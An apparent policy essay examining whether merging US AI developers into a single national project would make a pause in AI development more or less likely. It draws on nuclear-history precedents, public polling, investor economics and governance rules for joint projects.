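In their Forethought essay, Hadshar and Davidson warn that merging AI companies could make the United States less likely to pause at the crucial time, even if it lengthened the country's lead. If the government had merged the companies partly to build AGI before China, a pause would seem to contradict that purpose. The president would have spent money and political capital on getting ahead, and would have to explain why the project was giving up some of its lead.

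They present this as a possibility and offer no evidence for it, but American officials have already described a single project in these terms. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A project that began this way would probably appoint people who believed in the race and judge them by how far ahead they were.

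The race story could also become less persuasive as the lead grew. A president whose project was two years ahead could say that the country had won for now and had time to be careful. If a government merged the companies after an AI disaster, it would publicly justify the merger on safety grounds, but such a government would probably order a pause even without a merger.

Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful, which a merger would remove. Hadshar and Davidson point out that rivals expose each other's mistakes, publish safety research to look more responsible, and may build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. They don't know whether these incentives outweigh the pressure to rush. In a single project, the motivation to stop would have to come from its own leaders or the government overseeing them.

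### What Washington wants

President Trump has consistently opposed slowing AI development. Within two days of Amodei's September essay, he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News and the Associated Press reported.

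He repeated the position to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that he told them the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI. Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled* quotes him conceding that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote use of American AI chips in data centres in five countries. So the administration is willing to slow only China's AI development.

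A national project set up before Trump's term ends in January 2029 would presumably answer to him. Judging by his record, he would not halt it because of a researcher's warning, though he might after an accident. The accord he signed with the companies in September and his agreement with Xi to talk about AI risks suggest that he doesn't dismiss the danger entirely.

Most American voters want slower AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted between 24 and 28 September, in which 64 per cent said the pace was too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while no more than about half said the same of competing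 with China. Three-quarters of Democrats thought development was too fast, but only about half of Republicans did, so a Republican president has less reason to listen to these concerns.

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, found that 55 per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Asked to choose between safe development and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73 per cent chose safety and 23 per cent chose staying ahead. Balara (2025) had found a similar split for Fox News the previous December, when eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

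Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before the summer's incidents, and companies and the government carried on. The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63 per cent in February 2026, almost the same as in AP-NORC's September survey, with another 16 per cent unsure. Among people with an opinion, the share was about 75 per cent in Pew's survey and about 65 per cent in AP-NORC's. The questions differed, so concern has not necessarily fallen, but the surveys show no sign that the attack on Hugging Face turned the public against AI.

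People can also support a slowdown in a poll without giving anything up. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans polled that same month wanted to slow development but not stop it. Their support might weaken if a real pause reduced the value of their savings. The Daily Beast's *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to ‘Foolish’ Leaders* recounts that global shares fell to an 18-month low after the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, amid fears that the new Congress would slow AI. Trump blamed Democrats and their voters for the loss in people's retirement accounts. An official who paused a national project could expect the same accusation.

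Congress may still push harder than the public. Democrats plan several bills on AI and data centres for January, and some won their seats on promises to regulate AI. Common Dreams reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to "pause advanced AI development with urgency". Sanders has asked the new Democratic majority to do the same. But Trump could veto such a law, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

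If a single project depended on yearly funding from Congress, either chamber could refuse to fund it, and the president could not veto the refusal. Congress can't cut off private investors' money in the same way. Supporters of a single project seldom mention this advantage. It would disappear if the project earned its own income by selling AI services, or if most members of Congress didn't know what they were funding, as with the Manhattan Project.

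### Four decisions to stop or continue

The Manhattan Project was a single project, run by the US Army with British help, and the president could have ended it with an order. Its original purpose was to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. In late 1944 an American intelligence mission in Strasbourg found papers showing that German physicists were far from building a weapon. The mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, wrote in *Alsos* (1947) that he told an officer it was wonderful that the United States would not have to use its own bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

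Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left on Christmas Eve 1944 because Germany had abandoned its bomb project. His departure didn't slow the work. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalled why colleagues who shared his doubts stayed. Many were curious whether the bomb would work, some expected it to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists there were content to let someone else decide how to use their work.

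Germany surrendered in May 1945. In June the Franck Report, written by seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory led by James Franck, argued against a surprise attack on Japan. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island, and warned that surprise use would start an arms race. The scientists did not ask the government to stop making bombs. They estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. A panel of senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised within days that no demonstration was likely to end the war, and the army bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

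The war with Japan gave Truman a reason unrelated to Germany to continue the project, so it didn't carry on just out of habit. Money also mattered. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the wartime economy for Roosevelt, warned Roosevelt in a memorandum that spending was approaching $2 billion. If the project failed, he wrote, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". When the war ended in August, the project still had a lead of several years. In July 1946, while an American plan for international control of atomic energy was before the United Nations, the United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific.

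Three years later the government had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the only American developer of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists what to do. On 30 October the eight members present, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort, though they thought it had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Six of them said the country should never build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to promise not to build one either, and expected existing methods to detect a test by any country that broke the promise.

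The Commission itself voted three to two against a crash programme, but the decision was Truman's. Military leaders and members of Congress were pressing him to go ahead. On 31 January 1950 he met his three chief advisers for about seven minutes. According to Richard Rhodes in *Dark Sun* (1995), he asked whether the Russians could do it, and when they said yes, he decided he had no choice. He announced publicly that he had directed the Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons".

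The United States first tested a full hydrogen bomb design in 1952, three years before the Soviet Union did. Herbert York, who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the country could safely have waited. If York was right, Truman had a bigger lead than he needed, but he couldn't have known that. In 1942 American scientists had likewise feared a German programme that turned out to be far behind. Leaders who don't know how big their lead is will tend to act as if it were small.

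Three rival governments, the American, Soviet and British, observed a joint moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961. Each had its own weapons laboratories and could test whenever it chose. In August 1958 Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of negotiations on a test ban, if the Soviet Union also stopped. His science advisers had concluded that spring that a ban would on balance favour the United States, because it was ahead. After a last Soviet test on 3 November, none of the three tested a weapon for almost 34 months.

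Development didn't stop completely during the moratorium. Eisenhower allowed Los Alamos to carry out secret experiments with tiny nuclear yields, which the government did not count as weapons tests. The pause in weapons tests held until the Soviet Union, which had secretly prepared to resume, announced on 30 August 1961 that it would test again. It exploded a bomb two days later and went on to set off dozens, including the largest in history. The United States resumed testing within two weeks of that first explosion. In March 1962 Kennedy told Americans that he would never again offer an uninspected moratorium.

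From 2014 to 2017 the US government also paused some gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities to learn how it might become more dangerous. In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories had accidents involving anthrax and bird flu, and a worker found forgotten vials of smallpox. On 17 October the White House announced that the government would not fund new studies likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals, and asked researchers to pause existing work voluntarily. The National Institutes of Health later exempted some projects, and lifted the pause in December 2017 after the health department had set up an extra review for such studies.

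In this case, many laboratories stopped without being merged because one government paid for much of the work. The restriction covered only federal money, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue. Officials also knew that funding could resume once a new review process existed, and creating it took three years.

In these four cases, both single projects continued, and both stops involved several separate organisations. Four cases are too few to show that single projects are worse at stopping, and the circumstances also differed. Truman faced a war in 1945 and a new Soviet bomb in 1949, while Eisenhower acted when both sides wanted talks, and no enemy was racing to finish the virus research. In both single projects, a president who had the power to stop did not want to, even when experts inside the project advised him to hold back.

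### How far nuclear history applies to AI

Gibbons warns that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. She notes that a nuclear weapon does harm directly, while AI models can do harm later, when people misuse systems that a company has released. Nuclear weapons are also not sold to the public. This weakens the comparison with Los Alamos, because halting an AI project would interrupt a business with millions of customers.

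She does find the comparison useful on one point, the danger of giving individuals enormous responsibility. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of AI companies make consequential decisions about which models to release. She also mentions that some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. A single AI project would concentrate such decisions further, which is good if the person in charge wants to stop. But Truman's seven-minute meeting shows how quickly one person can decide to continue.

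The risk to the developer is also different. Building a hydrogen bomb did not endanger Truman unless somebody else built one too, whereas an AI system that escaped control would endanger its own developer first. The one similar nuclear episode came in 1942, when physicists wondered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, claimed 14 years later in *Atomic Quest* (1956) that he and Oppenheimer had agreed never to make the bomb unless calculations showed this was impossible, though they believed Germany was ahead. The calculations were reassuring, so the agreement was never tested.

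If his memory was accurate, some people in a race will commit to stopping when they believe that continuing would kill everyone. That belief would be harder to reach about AI, because physicists could calculate whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and no equivalent calculation exists for losing control of an AI system. Leaders of a single AI project would be more likely to face something like the 1949 dispute, in which respected experts disagreed and a rival was thought to be close.

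### Investors and idle chips

A merged company would have no domestic rival, but it would still have shareholders, lenders and data centres. Anthropic is the first test of how investors respond when a frontier developer delays its own work. It went public on 19 November 2026, and WPXI reported that the offering raised a record $81 billion. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and later settled around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

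Amodei announced the six-week delay and Anthropic's other restrictions on 30 November, writing that such setbacks had led to "costly delays". The shares rose 15.9 per cent that day to $106.45. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time, so investors may have welcomed the announcement more than those advocates did.

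One price move is weak evidence that investors reward caution. The shares had fallen below their $83 offer price during the previous week, as Parekh reported, and closed that Friday at about $91.88, so they had already risen by more than 10 per cent without any announcement of a delay. Amodei's essay also contained several pieces of news, including a call for a law that would restrain his competitors. Shareholders might have bought because of that proposal, or because dozens of engineers were fixing security problems.

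Economists usually measure the effect of news with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract that expected return from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (*a* + *b* × market return)

Here *a* is the share's usual daily gain and *b* its sensitivity to the market. Estimating both, along with the size of the share's ordinary daily swings, typically takes months of trading data. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, so nobody could say what an ordinary day looked like.

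Six weeks is also too short to hurt investors much. If a delay postpones all of a company's future profits, and investors discount later profits by 10 per cent a year, a six-week delay lowers the company's value by about 1.1 per cent. For a company worth $1.3 trillion, that is about $14 billion, well within the normal weekly change in its value. A one-year stop would lower its value by 9.1 per cent, or about $118 billion, and a two-year stop by 17 per cent. This calculation overstates the loss if existing models keep earning money, and understates it if rivals take customers.

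If a company also lost a quarter of its future business to competitors during a one-year stop, its value would fall by about 32 per cent by the same method. A merged company with no close rival would lose only the 9 per cent. Its shareholders would therefore object less, which is a point in favour of consolidation. They might still object to losing $118 billion, and a monopoly's share price would probably already include years of expected growth.

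Debt would leave a company less room to pause than shareholders would. Suppose a merged company owns $300 billion worth of AI chips that last five years, and paid for two-thirds of them with loans at 6 per cent. The chips lose $60 billion in value each year even if they sit idle, and interest adds $12 billion. If training used 40 per cent of the chips, a pause would leave the company with about $29 billion a year in depreciation and interest on idle chips. It could rent those chips to customers, if enough customers wanted them, or use them for safety research, but neither option might be enough if it had borrowed on the promise of a better model next year.

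Executives can also recognise the danger and still not stop. After the midterms, Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI and urged the industry to depart from its "default path". According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. A merger would remove the excuse that a domestic competitor would go ahead anyway, but the loans and the Chinese rival would remain.

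### Who pays and who can overrule the decision

The form of the single project determines who loses by stopping and who can reverse the order:

| Project | Who bears the cost of stopping | Who can overrule a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Merged company | Shareholders, lenders and staff who own shares | Directors, large shareholders |
| Government ministry | Taxpayers, and officials who promised a lead | The president |
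| Joint international project | Member governments, often unequally | Members acting together, or one that leaves and continues alone |

A company's board can have the formal authority to make a decision but be forced to reverse it if enough staff threaten to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had no duty to maximise investors' profits, dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he returned within five days. The dispute wasn't about a pause, but a board that ordered one could meet the same resistance. Staff of a merged company would have fewer places to go, so its board could hold out longer. But an employee who thought the company reckless would also find it harder to move to a more careful rival.

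A ministry has no shareholders, but a stop can ruin the official who orders it, because everyone can see who allowed China to catch up during a pause, while nobody can point to a disaster that the pause prevented. Byrnes's memorandum of 1945 shows an official worrying about this kind of visible failure. A president could also quickly overrule a cautious director, and Hadshar and Davidson observe that the fewer the projects, the more closely each would work with the White House. A president who wanted to stop could also meet resistance from Congress, since the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits how long a president may refuse to spend money that Congress has provided.

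In a joint project, the voting rule can matter more than the members' attitudes. Suppose five governments run the project, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of wanting to stop. If stopping requires all five, the project stops about 3 per cent of the time. If a majority is enough, it stops half the time. If continuing requires all five, it stops about 97 per cent of the time. Governments that wanted a cautious project could therefore agree to require unanimity to continue before anyone knew what the threshold would look like. However, this rule would also let any member threaten to stop the work to win unrelated concessions, such as on trade.

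A veto is weaker if one member does most of the work. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented on 4 July 1945, before the first bomb was tested, and American officials treated its consent as little more than a formality. In January 1948 Britain gave up the veto in return for limited technical cooperation. Partners in a joint AI project could lose their vetoes in a similar way if most of the chips, data centres and best researchers were in one country, because that country could continue without them and they would know it.
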